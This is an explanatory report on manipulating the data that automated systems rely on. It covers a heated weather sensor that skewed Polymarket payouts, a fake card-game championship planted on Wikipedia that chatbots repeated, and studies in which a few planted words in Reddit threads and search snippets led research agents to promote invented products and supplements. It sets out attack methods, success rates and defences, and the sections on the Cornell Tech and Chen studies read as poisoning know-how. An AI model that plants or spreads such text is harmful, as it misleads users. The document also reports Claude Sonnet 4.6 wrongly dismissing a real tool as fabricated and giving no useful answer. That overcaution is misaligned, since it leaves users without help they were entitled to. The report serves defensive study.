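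Every control has worked, yet the database contains a false temperature for Paris. The thermometer correctly measured the air around it, but that air no longer represented the air over the airport, and nothing in the database could reveal this. An auditor would find no unauthorised login or edited row, because the person with the heater didn't need write access.

Database controls still matter because they stop the kind of edit an insider seems to have made at ISW. But to guard against tampering at the point of measurement, the station itself needs protection, such as a fence, a camera or an alarm on the housing. Hallali said weather stations are "designed to measure the atmosphere, not to resist deliberate interference". That design was reasonable when hardly anyone had a motive to interfere. A second thermometer in the same housing would help detect a broken sensor but not a heater, which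 would warm both thermometers.

### Checking a reading against its neighbours

The simplest automatic check, which compares a reading with what is normal for the place and season, would have been useless here. Météo-France's *Fiche climatologique* for the station gives an average April high of 15.8°C and an April record of 28.6°C, so 21.9°C is warm but unremarkable.

The speed of the rise is much more revealing. On 15 April the reading rose 5.0°C in twelve minutes, at a time of day when the air was already cooling. A program that flagged any reading more than 3°C above the one twelve minutes earlier would have caught both spikes. But a program that compared each minute's reading with the last and allowed changes of up to 1°C could have missed the 15 April spike if the rise was steady, because it would have averaged about 0.4°C a minute.

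The best evidence comes from other stations. Bubblemaps, a French analytics firm, found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike, and Hallali and Marquis said the same. The following example uses the real Charles de Gaulle readings from 15 April, but the three neighbouring stations and their readings are invented.

| Station | Before | Twelve minutes later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
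| Charles de Gaulle (real) | 16.9°C | 21.9°C | +5.0°C |
| Neighbour A (invented) | 17.4°C | 17.3°C | −0.1°C |
| Neighbour B (invented) | 17.0°C | 16.8°C | −0.2°C |
| Neighbour C (invented) | 16.5°C | 16.4°C | −0.1°C |

The program takes the median, or middle value, of the neighbours' readings so that one faulty neighbour can't distort the result much. The median is 17.0°C before the spike and 16.8°C after it. The Charles de Gaulle reading therefore goes from 0.1°C below the median to 5.1°C above it, a shift of 5.2°C. The program would flag this shift if its threshold were 2°C.

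Testing for a change in the temperature gap between stations is better than testing the size of the gap, because some stations are always a little warmer than others. Le Bourget airport, for instance, is 44 metres lower than Charles de Gaulle (NOAA, 2025), which alone would normally make it about 0.3°C warmer.

When the program flags a reading, it should hold the payment rather than delete the reading. No such check was in place for the Paris bets. In the opinion piece *A Polymarket-linked bet on the weather in France* (2026), a meteorologist writes that the most worrying part is that the spike triggered no automated safeguard before the bets settled. As with the bet on Myrnohrad, Polymarket's dispute process did not stop the payout.

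Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, flagged the first spike and then the second. But Polymarket was still using the station nine days after the first spike, so their warning did not prevent another payout.

### False alarms and slow tampering

A real change in the weather can also fail this check. Suppose a cold front moving at 40 kilometres an hour reaches Charles de Gaulle and lowers the temperature by 6°C in a few minutes. Le Bourget is about 8 kilometres away, so the front may take another twelve minutes to get there. Until then, a program that flags sudden falls as well as rises would wrongly flag the Charles de Gaulle reading. Waiting half an hour prevents this false alarm, because the neighbouring stations soon show the same fall.

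Waiting doesn't help if the event never reaches the neighbouring stations. A heat burst is a rare event in which air sinks out of a dying thunderstorm and warms as it compresses. The ground temperature can jump several degrees within minutes, often in the evening, while the humidity drops. Suppose a heat burst raised the temperature at Charles de Gaulle from 17.0°C to 22.5°C but missed all three neighbouring stations. The readings would look very much like those of 15 April. A program that deleted them would record the wrong high for the day and pay the wrong traders.

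Someone would then have to check other measurements, such as wind, because a heat burst usually brings strong gusts and a hairdryer beside a thermometer does not. Hallali said humidity plunged during the second spike, while Marquis was quoted as saying that relative humidity did not change, and it is unclear whether they meant the same evening. A fall in relative humidity would not prove tampering, because warm air can hold more water vapour. Heating air from 16.9°C to 21.9°C without changing its water content lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, for example from 60% to 44%. The dew point, the temperature at which the vapour would start to condense, is more useful because it stays the same if somebody merely heats the air but usually falls in a heat burst, when the sinking air is dry.

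The choice of comparison also affects the number of false alarms. DRAAF Grand Est's *bilan climatique avril 2026* (2026), a climate summary from a regional agriculture office, notes large day-to-day temperature changes in the first half of that April, which are common in spring. A program that flagged any day 4°C warmer than the one before would have raised alarms over accurate readings.

A patient cheat could avoid the alarm. A single degree can decide these bets, so on a day with a true high of 18°C, warming the sensor by 1.5°C over half an hour could change the winning temperature. This would pass both tests, since the limits in the example are 3°C for the rise and 2°C for the shift. Tighter limits would catch it, but they could also raise false alarms on ordinary afternoons, when sunshine at one station and cloud at the next can produce a difference of 1.5°C. The check is therefore good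 at catching crude tampering like April's, but much weaker against someone who knows the limits.

### The move to Le Bourget

On 19 April Polymarket switched its Paris bets to the station at Le Bourget. It did not cancel the April contracts or refund the losing side, according to Mealha. Someone had apparently learned to manipulate the old station, but the podcast host Aakash Gupta, whom BeInCrypto cites, argued that moving to another nearby station does little to reduce the risk. He seems right, because the new station is also a single point of failure, and anyone who can warm one thermometer can probably warm another.

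Polymarket could have used both stations and held payment whenever their readings diverged sharply. Someone would then have had to heat two sensors 8 kilometres apart at the same time, which is possible but takes more planning and probably an accomplice. This would sometimes delay a payment, as would a rule requiring two war maps to agree.

The same weakness exists outside betting. Parametric insurance pays out when a measurement crosses an agreed threshold, without the customer having to prove a loss, and Hallali's firm certifies such policies for clients at Charles de Gaulle. *A Polymarket-linked bet on the weather in France* also lists weather derivatives and some catastrophe bonds, and argues that most of these contracts rely on very limited data. Hallali's firm sells the checking, so he has a commercial interest in raising this concern, but the April payouts support the concern.

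No public account of the case involves an AI agent. An agent told to pay a policy when the Charles de Gaulle reading passed 21°C would probably have paid on 15 April, since the reading was plausible and came from the national weather service. An agent with access to readings from neighbouring stations could have run the check above, but only if its developer had told it to or it had reason to doubt the reading.

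Pilots and air traffic controllers also use the station, and Hallali warned that false data could be dangerous. For take-off, a falsely high temperature is probably safer than a falsely low one. Aircraft perform worse in hot air, so the crew or their software would respond to a high reading by planning for a longer run or a lighter load. If someone cooled the sensor, they would expect more lift and thrust than the aircraft could produce.

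## A fake championship that chatbots repeated from Wikipedia

Ron Stoner, a security engineer, invented a world title in a card game and added it to Wikipedia to get AI systems to repeat it. By Stoner's own account, several chatbots with web search did. By contrast, none of the public accounts of the Myrnohrad, OpenStreetMap and Paris cases shows an AI system repeating the false information.

### A $12 website and one paragraph

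6 Nimmt! is a real 1994 card game by Wolfgang Kramer. As far as Stoner knows, it has no world championship, so a made-up champion would contradict nothing in a chatbot's training data or search results. The subject is also obscure. Stoner estimates that a search for the champion returns about ten useful pages, so one new page could dominate the results.

Stoner registered the domain 6nimmt.com for about $12 and had a language model write a press release with quotes and a description of falling confetti. In the invented story, Stoner beat players from more than twenty countries in Munich in January 2025. Stoner then added a paragraph about the victory to Wikipedia's article on the game, citing only 6nimmt.com, and finished the whole job in about twenty minutes.

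According to Stoner, the paragraph had been on Wikipedia since early 2025. The account of the experiment came out in 2026, and The Register's *Yet another experiment proves it's too damn simple to poison large language* (2026) covered it in late April. Somebody removed the paragraph within minutes of Stoner's post. If Stoner's dates are right, the false title had by then survived for more than a year on a page that few people watch.

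### How one author came to look like two sources

At first, the only evidence for the championship was a press release on an unfamiliar website. Stoner then summarised the press release on Wikipedia and cited the website. Readers who followed the footnote found a page that agreed with the article, because Stoner had based the article on that page. A chatbot that searched for the champion could find two matching texts, one of them from an encyclopedia with a good reputation. Neither text revealed that the same person had written both.

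Agreement between two pages is good evidence if their writers learned of the event separately. If a Munich newspaper had sent a reporter to the tournament, and its article had named the same winner as the organiser's press release, the match would very unlikely have been chance. But Stoner could have written the same Wikipedia paragraph whether or not the tournament took place, so the paragraph added no evidence to the press release.

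Stoner calls this circular citation, although strictly speaking it is a chain, since Wikipedia cites the website and the website cites no source. A citation becomes circular when an outside publication copies a false claim from Wikipedia and an editor then cites that publication as proof. Chatbots could contribute to this. If a blogger published a chatbot's answer about the championship, a well-meaning editor might add the blog to the article as a second source. Nobody has reported this happening with the 6 Nimmt! title.

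A suspicious reader could have noticed the similar phrasing on the two pages, which Stoner says suggests copying. Stoner also recommends that AI companies filter out recently added Wikipedia text that cites only one site, if that site was registered at about the same time. A filter that looked only at recent additions would have stopped catching the fake Wikipedia paragraph long before Stoner went public, because by then it was more than a year old. Comparing the edit date with the domain's registration date would still have worked, though an attacker could get around that by buying an old domain.

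### What three screenshots can show

Stoner asked "a few" chatbots, "Can you tell me who the 6nimmt world champion is?" and published screenshots of three answers. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one reader quoted the answers' phrases "surprisingly serious tournament circuit" and "massive online community". Another complained of duplicate citations to Wikipedia, so at least one chatbot had apparently used the article.

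The chatbots probably did give these answers, but three screenshots can't show how often chatbots would repeat such a claim, because Stoner does not report how many chatbots were tested, how many times each was asked the question, or whether any expressed doubt.

The question was also easy to get wrong. Its wording implied that a champion existed, and it spelled the game "6nimmt", as in the domain name, which may have pushed the fake site up the search results. Above all, there was no competing answer. Someone who invented a new world chess champion would be competing with thousands of accurate pages. Yang and colleagues did get agents to repeat false answers on well-known subjects, but they controlled the search results.

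The most serious gap is the lack of a control, which leaves it unclear how much the Wikipedia paragraph mattered. A better experiment would use four invented champions, each for a different but equally obscure game. The first would appear only on a website, the second only in a Wikipedia paragraph, the third in both, and the fourth in neither. The experimenter would then ask each chatbot the same question about each game many times. If the website alone fooled the chatbots as often as the website and Wikipedia together, the Wikipedia edit was unnecessary.

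Two similar stunts suggest that it may have been. Newser's *It Was Frighteningly Easy to Make AI Believe a Hot Dog Lie* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote an article on his personal website ranking himself first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. He based the ranking on a championship in South Dakota that doesn't exist. The security expert Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes Germain's report that leading chatbots were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later. The programmer Simon Willison described the other stunt in *I won a championship that doesn't exist*, a thread posted by SEJeff about Stoner's experiment. Willison wrote that in September 2024 a blog entry and a YouTube caption had been enough to name a whale "Teresa T", and that for a few weeks any chatbot with web search would confidently give that name.

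Germain and Willison each got chatbots to repeat a claim without using Wikipedia. Neither compared the results with those for a claim on Wikipedia, so Wikipedia's reputation may still have made the 6 Nimmt! claim more convincing or helped it last. It is safer to conclude that chatbots will repeat an uncontested claim from the web than that they repeated this one because of Wikipedia's reputation.

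Several readers on Hacker News objected that none of this is specific to language models. One said they would have searched Google for the champion, probably found the same pages, and had no reason to doubt them. The objection is fair, because the experiment tested web search at least as much as the models. Others replied that many people trust a chatbot's answer without opening its sources, and may assume the software has already evaluated them. Another reader compared the experiment to putting rocks on a road to prove that driving is dangerous. The false paragraph did stay on Wikipedia for over a year, and Stoner apologizes to the site.

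Stoner expects more harm when an agent acts on what it finds. Suppose the organisers of a games festival had told an agent to invite the reigning 6 Nimmt! champion and book them a flight. The agent would probably have found Stoner's name and bought the ticket. This is inference, since Stoner tested only answers to a question, and nobody is known to have acted on them.

### A German minister's extra name

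People copied false information from Wikipedia long before chatbots did. On 8 February 2009, the evening before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg officially became Germany's economy minister, an anonymous prankster added "Wilhelm" to his ten given names on Wikipedia. The Local's *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media* reports that the mass-market newspaper Bild printed the false name on its front page the next day. Many other newspapers, websites and television stations used it too. The news site Spiegel Online had received the correct name from the news agency DPA, but the article's writer checked only Wikipedia.

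According to Slashdot's *False Fact On Wikipedia Proves Itself*, someone removed "Wilhelm" from the Wikipedia entry and asked for proof of the name. Other editors soon found an article on Spiegel's website in which the minister seemed to recite it. He may have recited a full name, but the version in the article had apparently come from Wikipedia while the false edit was in place. Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009) adds that "Wilhelm" was then restored to the entry with a press story as its source. By 12 February the entry was correct again, and Bild and Spiegel Online had published corrections.

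The prankster had written only one false entry, which journalists then repeated in good faith. Bild and Spiegel Online are separate companies, but they were not independent sources for the name because both had relied on Wikipedia. If a chatbot with web search had existed that Monday, it would have found far more support for "Wilhelm" than Stoner ever created for the 6 Nimmt! title, and a count of reputable publications would have made the false name seem very reliable.

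The true name was easy to find, however, since both DPA and the minister had it. Haase, writing that spring, notes that Wikipedia editors immediately asked for a source for the extra name on the article's talk page, but that many journalists didn't look there. Haase blames the journalists for passing off copying as research. The 6 Nimmt! paragraph was harder to catch because it had a citation and there was no real champion to complain.

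Spiegel Online concluded that Wikipedia could never be the only source for journalistic work, but a second source helps only if it didn't take the claim from Wikipedia. Why Evolution Is True's *Wikipedia is an error multiplier* (2014) describes two Wikipedia editors who tried to verify a suspicious term. They found it elsewhere, but every use traced back to Wikipedia, and the article on the term was eventually deleted. According to the post, whole websites copy Wikipedia and so "seem to form independent confirmations of the errors". An agent could in principle do the same tracing, but following each page's sources and dates takes much longer than counting the pages that agree.

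### Claims a chatbot looks up and claims it has learned

A chatbot can get a false claim from a web search it runs when someone asks a question, or from its training data. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, explains the difference in its report on Germain's hot-dog test and says that Germain deliberately targeted web search. The speed of the result supports this, because developers do not normally collect a new web page, train a model on it and release that model within a day. The phrase "training data" in the title of Schneier's post is therefore almost certainly wrong. Readers on Hacker News similarly thought that the chatbots in Stoner's screenshots had searched the web.

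When a chatbot looks up a claim, removing the claim from the page can correct the next answer, because the search tool fetches the new version. This may take a while if the tool uses a stored copy. In the 6 Nimmt! case, removing the Wikipedia paragraph might not have been enough, because it did not affect the press release on 6nimmt.com. Stoner's public confession probably helped more. One reader on Hacker News reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, asked about the champion after Stoner's post came out, found the post and warned of a possible hoax.

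A claim learned in training is instead stored in the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The developer collects a huge amount of text, which according to Anthropic includes personal websites and blog posts, and training software adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting that text. After that, the model doesn't need the original pages. If a developer had copied Wikipedia in December 2025 and trained a model on the copy, the model could have learned that Stoner was champion and still said so in May 2026, after the paragraph was gone, because editing Wikipedia changes neither the copy nor the weights.

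Giving such a model web search might not help much, because the corrected Wikipedia article would omit the championship without stating that Stoner was never champion. For a reliable fix, the developer would have to train the model further or replace it with one trained on cleaner data.

Stoner predicts that because the paragraph stood for so long, every leading model trained on a copy of Wikipedia from that period has absorbed or will absorb the fake title, and that the effect will be "effectively permanent". Stoner offers no example of a model that has done so. The prediction is also too strong, because a model doesn't retain every sentence in its training data, and companies regularly replace their models.

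As evidence of the wider danger, Stoner cites research in which a small number of documents corrupted a model during training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that as few as 250 malicious documents could corrupt a model, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. But those documents planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when a prompt contains a certain phrase. The experiment didn't test whether a model would learn one false fact, and 250 documents are far more than one paragraph. Other websites may have copied the paragraph, which would put it into the training data more than once, but nobody has counted the copies.

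A simple, direct test would be to take a model whose training data ended after early 2025 but before Stoner's post, turn off web search, and ask who won the 6 Nimmt! world championship. The answer "Ron Stoner" would be strong evidence that the model had learned the claim. Another name would prove little, since models sometimes invent answers. Models trained on later data would be less useful because that data may also include Stoner's confession.

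## Tests of research agents with text added to pages they often read

Stoner's experiment with the 6 Nimmt! title lacked a control, but in May 2026 a team at Cornell Tech published a test that had one. The team altered search results privately and compared the reports that AI agents wrote with and without the change. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that a sentence about an invented product, added to one page, often got the product into the report. (This is a different Zhang from the one who led the Amazon tests of planted refund claims.)

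The test used deep-research agents, which run many web searches and write a report with citations. The altered pages contained text that members of the public can add or edit, as on Reddit. The agents came to depend on a few Reddit threads because the same ones kept turning up in their searches. Unlike Polymarket's rules, the agents' instructions named no source that had to be trusted.

### The questions, the agents and the emulator

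Zhang and colleagues used 176 questions in 11 topics, such as cancelling Xfinity internet service, brunch in Detroit, dating apps for divorced men over 50 and which cryptocurrency to buy. A language model produced most of the questions by rewording a few starting ones. The team chose topics that tend to bring up user-generated content and where a manipulated answer could do harm. These questions favour the attack, so the results would probably be different for a question about the capital of France.

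The three agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, are research systems with public code. All three got Google results through the same service and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, but they handle what they find differently:

- STORM researches a subject from three perspectives, with three rounds of questions for each, and writes its report from all the answers. It retrieved about 28 web addresses per question.
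- Co-STORM generates a discussion between simulated experts. Whatever an expert cites goes into a shared store of notes, and the report draws on that store. It retrieved about 12 addresses per question.
- OmniThink builds a tree of subtopics, cuts the pages it finds into passages, and uses only the three passages closest in meaning to each section of the report. It retrieved about six addresses per question.

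An emulator called GeoStorm sat between each agent and the search service. When the results included a target page, GeoStorm added the planted text to that page's entry, and otherwise it passed the results on unchanged. So the text could reach an agent only if the agent's own searches found the page. The team considered it unethical to post anything on the live web and never did so.

### The same pages for different questions

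The attack depends on recurrence, the share of related questions for which an agent retrieves a given page. If an agent retrieves one thread for four of the eleven questions about brunch in Detroit, the thread's recurrence is 36%. Zhang and colleagues report a maximum recurrence of 48% for a user-generated page, so an agent could read one comment on such a page while answering nearly half the questions in its topic, however people phrase them.

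User-generated content made up 17 to 23% of the URLs the agents retrieved, and Reddit supplied 54 to 71% of that content. STORM found 163 user-generated pages that came up for at least two questions in the same topic, compared with 54 for Co-STORM and 40 for OmniThink. These pages were much more common in some topics than in others. STORM found 48 for cancelling Xfinity but only one for weight-loss supplements. The other two agents found none for weight-loss supplements, probably because health websites dominate those results.

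An edit could also affect more than one agent. STORM and Co-STORM had 37 recurring pages in common, out of the 181 that at least one of them found. But the two agents share some code and a search service, and an agent that uses another search engine might retrieve different pages.

### What the 38 to 51% figure counts

Exposure happens when an agent retrieves an altered page and uses it. The chance that a report mentions the invented product is then:

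Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention given exposure]

Suppose 100 people ask how to cancel Xfinity, and the agent retrieves the altered thread for 60 of them. If half of those 60 reports mention a fake cancellation service, 30 of the 100 people will read about it (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). A complete formula would also count mentions in reports where the agent hadn't retrieved the altered thread, but there were none, because the team had made up the products and an agent could learn of them only from the planted text.

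These are the results when GeoStorm added about 13 words to the search entry for one page:

| Agent | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The study's best-known result is that agents mentioned the fake product in 38 to 51% of the runs in which they had used the altered page. Descriptions of this range vary, but it comes from the table's column for mentions given exposure, which doesn't count citations of the page. Citations were more common, at 60 to 100% of those runs. A report can cite a thread for its genuine content without mentioning the fake product.

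The overall rate of 22 to 37% is more relevant to someone asking a question. Triedman seems to have used it too, since Indicator quotes him giving success rates of 20 to 40%. But this rate covers only runs where the team had assigned a target page, so it probably leaves out questions that had no suitable page.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is exposure rather than persuasion. That is right for Co-STORM's citations, because Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it used it. But their results suggest that persuasion was the bottleneck for product mentions, since all three agents were more likely to use the altered page than to mention the product after using it.

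Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised exposure to 66–88% and overall mentions to 33–46%. Altering every page the agent found in one online community raised STORM's overall mention rate further, to 51%, but OmniThink's fell to 20% even though its exposure rose to 86%.

The results also varied by product. After exposure, STORM mentioned a fake roadside assistance service in every run but never mentioned the fake cryptocurrency, BananaCoin. Co-STORM mentioned BananaCoin in 30% of exposed runs, and in one report presented it as an "emerging" investment alongside real ones. The team suggests that the model is less likely to accept unfamiliar names in financial advice.

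Results for single topics are noisy, so the averages over all topics are more reliable. In the main test, Co-STORM mentioned the fake Xfinity service in 41% of exposed runs. In a separate test of text length, on the same topic and again with about 13 words on one page, it did so in 72%.

### Search snippets, full threads and Wikipedia

The 13 words were added to search snippets, the extracts of about 25 words that a search engine shows under each link. Reddit blocks the simple requests these agents use to fetch pages, so by default they get only the snippet for a Reddit thread. The planted words therefore made up about a third of the text the agent received for that thread.

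GeoStorm wrote the 13 words directly into the search snippet. In practice, a search engine chooses which words of a page go into the snippet, and a new comment at the bottom of a long thread may never appear there. The test shows that 13 words can change a report once they are in a snippet, but it didn't test whether a 13-word Reddit comment would get that far.

A second test more closely imitated a real comment. The team took complete archived Reddit threads, with a median length of about 1,000 words, and added about 130 words to the end of each, changing up to three threads per topic.

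| Agent | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

The planted text made up less than 4% of the words the agents retrieved, yet between 18 and 31% of the reports mentioned the product. Zhang and colleagues compare these rates with those for one altered snippet and find little change for Co-STORM. But the full-thread test altered up to three pages, so the test with three altered snippets is a closer comparison. Against that test, the share of reports mentioning the product after the agent was exposed to the planted text fell by 9 to 12 percentage points for every agent. Longer pages seem to weaken the text's effect somewhat. Co-STORM's exposure also dropped by almost half, perhaps because it reads at most 1,000 words at each turn of its discussion and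 long threads leave less room for other pages.

The test put the planted text at the end of a thread, the least favourable position, so these rates could be higher in practice. They could also be lower, because the test assumed that the comment would survive. Moderators may delete a real comment before a search engine indexes it and an agent finds it.

Almost none of this evidence concerns Wikipedia, although the paper and much of the coverage mention it alongside Reddit. The full-page test used only Reddit threads. Wikipedia, Medium, Quora, Instagram and TikTok together supplied 6 to 9% of the URLs for user-generated content that the agents retrieved. The two sites also work differently, since strangers can change what others wrote on Wikipedia but can only add text on Reddit. Despite its weaknesses, Stoner's live experiment is more direct evidence about Wikipedia.

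### Questions about supplements

Zhang and colleagues also tested 460 questions about supplements, where bad advice could injure someone. They started from Reddit posts by people deciding whether to take something, and selected those that named certain research peptides (short chains of amino acids, many barely tested in humans) or drugs that some people take hoping to live longer, such as rapamycin. A language model turned each post into one question and kept any doses, illnesses or other medicines the person had mentioned.

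In this test, the reports recommended a fake compound 10% of the time. This is lower than the overall rates for the 11 topics, but a recommendation is a stricter measure than a mention. The questions came from Reddit and concerned substances with little formal evidence, so the planted text would have competed with fewer authoritative pages than it would for ordinary weight-loss pills. A seller could bottle almost anything under the fake compound's name.

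Companies already seem to be trying this on real forums. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a large Reddit community for supplements and experimental drugs, banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026). TechSpot reports that members can still discuss both in weekly threads. In their announcement, quoted in 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators blamed companies that were using the forum to influence AI search engines. They also blamed a surge of interest in peptides and a surge of AI-written material.

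One moderator described an example to 404 Media for *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Someone posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app and asked for advice about cholesterol, then added a link to the app after the thread had attracted comments. The moderator deleted the thread and believes the app's makers were behind it. Nobody has shown that this thread, or the others the moderators complained about, changed a chatbot's answer.

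Vivek (2026), in *Reddit’s AI is hunting brands that dress marketing slop up as honest*, reports that Reddit is also acting against marketers who plant fake conversations, using language models. Moderators have difficulty judging which comments are planted, because a planted comment about a good restaurant can read exactly like an honest one. The weekly threads avoid that judgement by restricting everyone, including people with a sincere question about peptides.

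### What commercial agents cite

The study did not attack any commercial product, although 404 Media describes the attack as working on the agents behind tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search. OpenAI and Google run their agents' searches on their own servers, where GeoStorm can't intercept the results. So Zhang and colleagues could only ask OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research the 176 questions and count the sources in the resulting reports.

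User-generated content accounted for 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%), but only 3 of the 748 by OpenAI's agent (0.4%). Gemini cited 102 user-generated pages for more than one question in a topic, and it cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity in its reports on 19 questions. OpenAI's agent relied mostly on established media, government sites and companies' own product pages.

Citation counts can't prove that Gemini is the more vulnerable of the two, though that is a reasonable guess. An agent may be influenced by a page it reads but doesn't cite, which could make OpenAI's agent look safer than it is. Google may also check its sources in ways that citation counts don't show.

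### Three defences and what they cost

The crudest defence is to block whole websites. Zhang and colleagues ran Co-STORM on all 176 questions with a filter that dropped every result from eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia. This removes any text planted on those sites, but also all their other content.

Blocking reduced the quality of the reports only slightly. The average report shrank from 547 to 514 words, and its citations fell from 14.9 to 12.9. A language model that graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth gave them 4.26 out of 5, down from 4.30. A measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The team argues that such scores miss what readers lose, such as first-hand experience of a product or a local's opinion of a restaurant. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure it. The results it did collect suggest that blocking does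 little harm to reports on many subjects.

A blocklist has another weakness, which is that an attacker can publish elsewhere. Stoner's $12 website would have passed this filter.

The second defence checks each retrieved text before the agent uses it. A language model could do this with one extra call per text. Checking only user-generated pages would increase the agents' calls by 7 to 11%, and checking every page would increase them by 33 to 61%. The paper calls this prohibitively expensive, which seems too strong for an increase of 7 to 11%. More seriously, a model might not be able to tell planted text from legitimate text, and the paper reports no test of this.

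The team did test less compute-intensive filters based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Some older attacks produce garbled text with high perplexity, which a filter can remove. The filters tested here scored between 0.62 and 0.68 at separating 300 snippets with planted text from 300 ordinary ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The planted text came from a language model and was more fluent than what people write on forums. A filter that removed surprising text would therefore discard honest posts first, but removing the least surprising text instead would penalise people who write well.

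The third defence looks for signs of manipulation in the finished report. For each successful attack, the team measured how similar the altered report was to a clean report on the same question, and compared this with the similarity between clean reports on different questions within the same topic. The altered reports were closer to their clean versions than the clean reports were to each other, and the team concluded that such checks don't work. The comparison is a little unfair because reports on different questions naturally differ more. Two clean reports on the same question would have made a better baseline. Still, the conclusion is probably right, since a single added recommendation changes little else in a report.

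### A wider test of search agents

GPT-4o-mini was old by the time of the study, and a newer model might have ignored the planted text. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 more recent models in June 2026. They also set a somewhat higher bar for a successful attack. The agent had to endorse the false claim, for example by recommending the fake product, although a recommendation with a caveat such as "consult your doctor" still counted.

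Chen and colleagues used 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model answered every question once with clean search results and six times with altered ones, for 308 cases per model. In the altered results, fabricated pages replaced the first result or the first three of ten. The study assumed that an attacker could get pages into those positions, so its rates are comparable with the Cornell Tech team's rates of mentions given exposure, not with that team's overall rates.

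Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed none of the false claims, and GPT-5.4-mini endorsed two in 264 altered cases, or 0.8%. At the other end, Gemini 3 Flash endorsed 31.4%. The average over the 13 models was 13.4%, but it depended heavily on the kind of alteration:

| What the altered results contained | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
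| False facts hidden in a page's code | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false claim in the snippet but not on the page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page with false expert authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three different pages that agreed | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages that formed a chain of citations | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Hidden instructions almost never worked, while hidden statements of fact worked more often with Gemini 3 Flash. The Amazon tests showed a similar gap once a filter was in place.

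Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash also endorsed a claim more often when more different pages supported it, in 39% of cases with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Adding copies of the same page or changing a page's position in the list made hardly any difference. The model apparently treated the three pages as independent sources, although one attacker had written them all.

A false claim that appeared only in the snippet succeeded 1.2% of the time in this test, against 38 to 51% in the Cornell Tech study. Part of the gap comes from this test's newer models and stricter measure of success. Another important difference is that the agent in this test could usually read the page behind the snippet, and the page did not support the claim, whereas the Cornell Tech agents usually had only the snippet from a Reddit thread. An agent that opens the page before using a claim may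 avoid much of the problem, though neither study tested that step separately.

Counting only endorsements understates the effect somewhat, because 15% of the citation-chain attacks that failed still moved the answer noticeably toward the attacker's claim. GPT-5.4-mini made these judgements, though it was also one of the models under test and had drafted the fabricated pages. Another company's model agreed with all its verdicts in a sample, so its multiple roles probably didn't distort the ranking much.

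Neither study tested an altered authoritative source. Chen and colleagues explicitly assumed that the attacker could not control government sites or Wikipedia. Their fake institutions had new names and no existing record, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of a false entry on a site that a model has good reason to trust.

### Warnings to the model and excessive suspicion

Chen and colleagues also tested a simple defence, instructing the agent to rank sources by quality, look for two or three independent ones and treat web content as possibly hostile. Endorsements fell from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. The instructions did not help Gemini 3 Flash against the chain of citations.

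The software around the model also changed the results. With the default set-up of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7 endorsed fewer false claims. Gemini 3 Flash endorsed slightly more overall, and its rate for a single page with false authority rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. The Cornell Tech team found similar differences between its three agents when they ran the same model. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that did well in one agent will do well in another.

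A good score on product recommendations may not carry over to other tasks either. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked for help choosing OpenClaw skills, add-ons that let an agent do things like book travel or run a payroll. Three fabricated pages recommended a skill that didn't exist. GPT-5.4-mini, which had resisted nearly everything in the main test, accepted the fake skill in all ten scenarios and gave the exact command to install it. An agent with permission to run commands could then have installed whatever an attacker had published under that name.

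Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the fake skills, but it also gave no helpful answer in any of the ten scenarios when the search results were clean. In eight of them, it dismissed OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe, although OpenClaw is real. When the researchers changed four of the scenarios so that the skill would only read information, such as flight prices, Claude stopped making that mistake but still failed to give a useful answer in three.

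## Experiments on which sources language models believe

The planted pages in Chen and colleagues' tests carried the names of invented institutions. Someone who alters a real reference source has two further advantages. The false claim appears under the source's name, and it reaches the agent in the same form as a true one. Several experiments from 2026 measure how much these advantages matter by keeping a claim fixed and changing its named source or how it reaches the model.

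### How far a source should move an answer

A model that abandons a right answer because a source disagreed hasn't necessarily trusted the source too much. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that it is fairer to judge the model by the evidence it had at the time, since good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer. When the relevant probabilities are available, Bayes' rule gives the ideal response.

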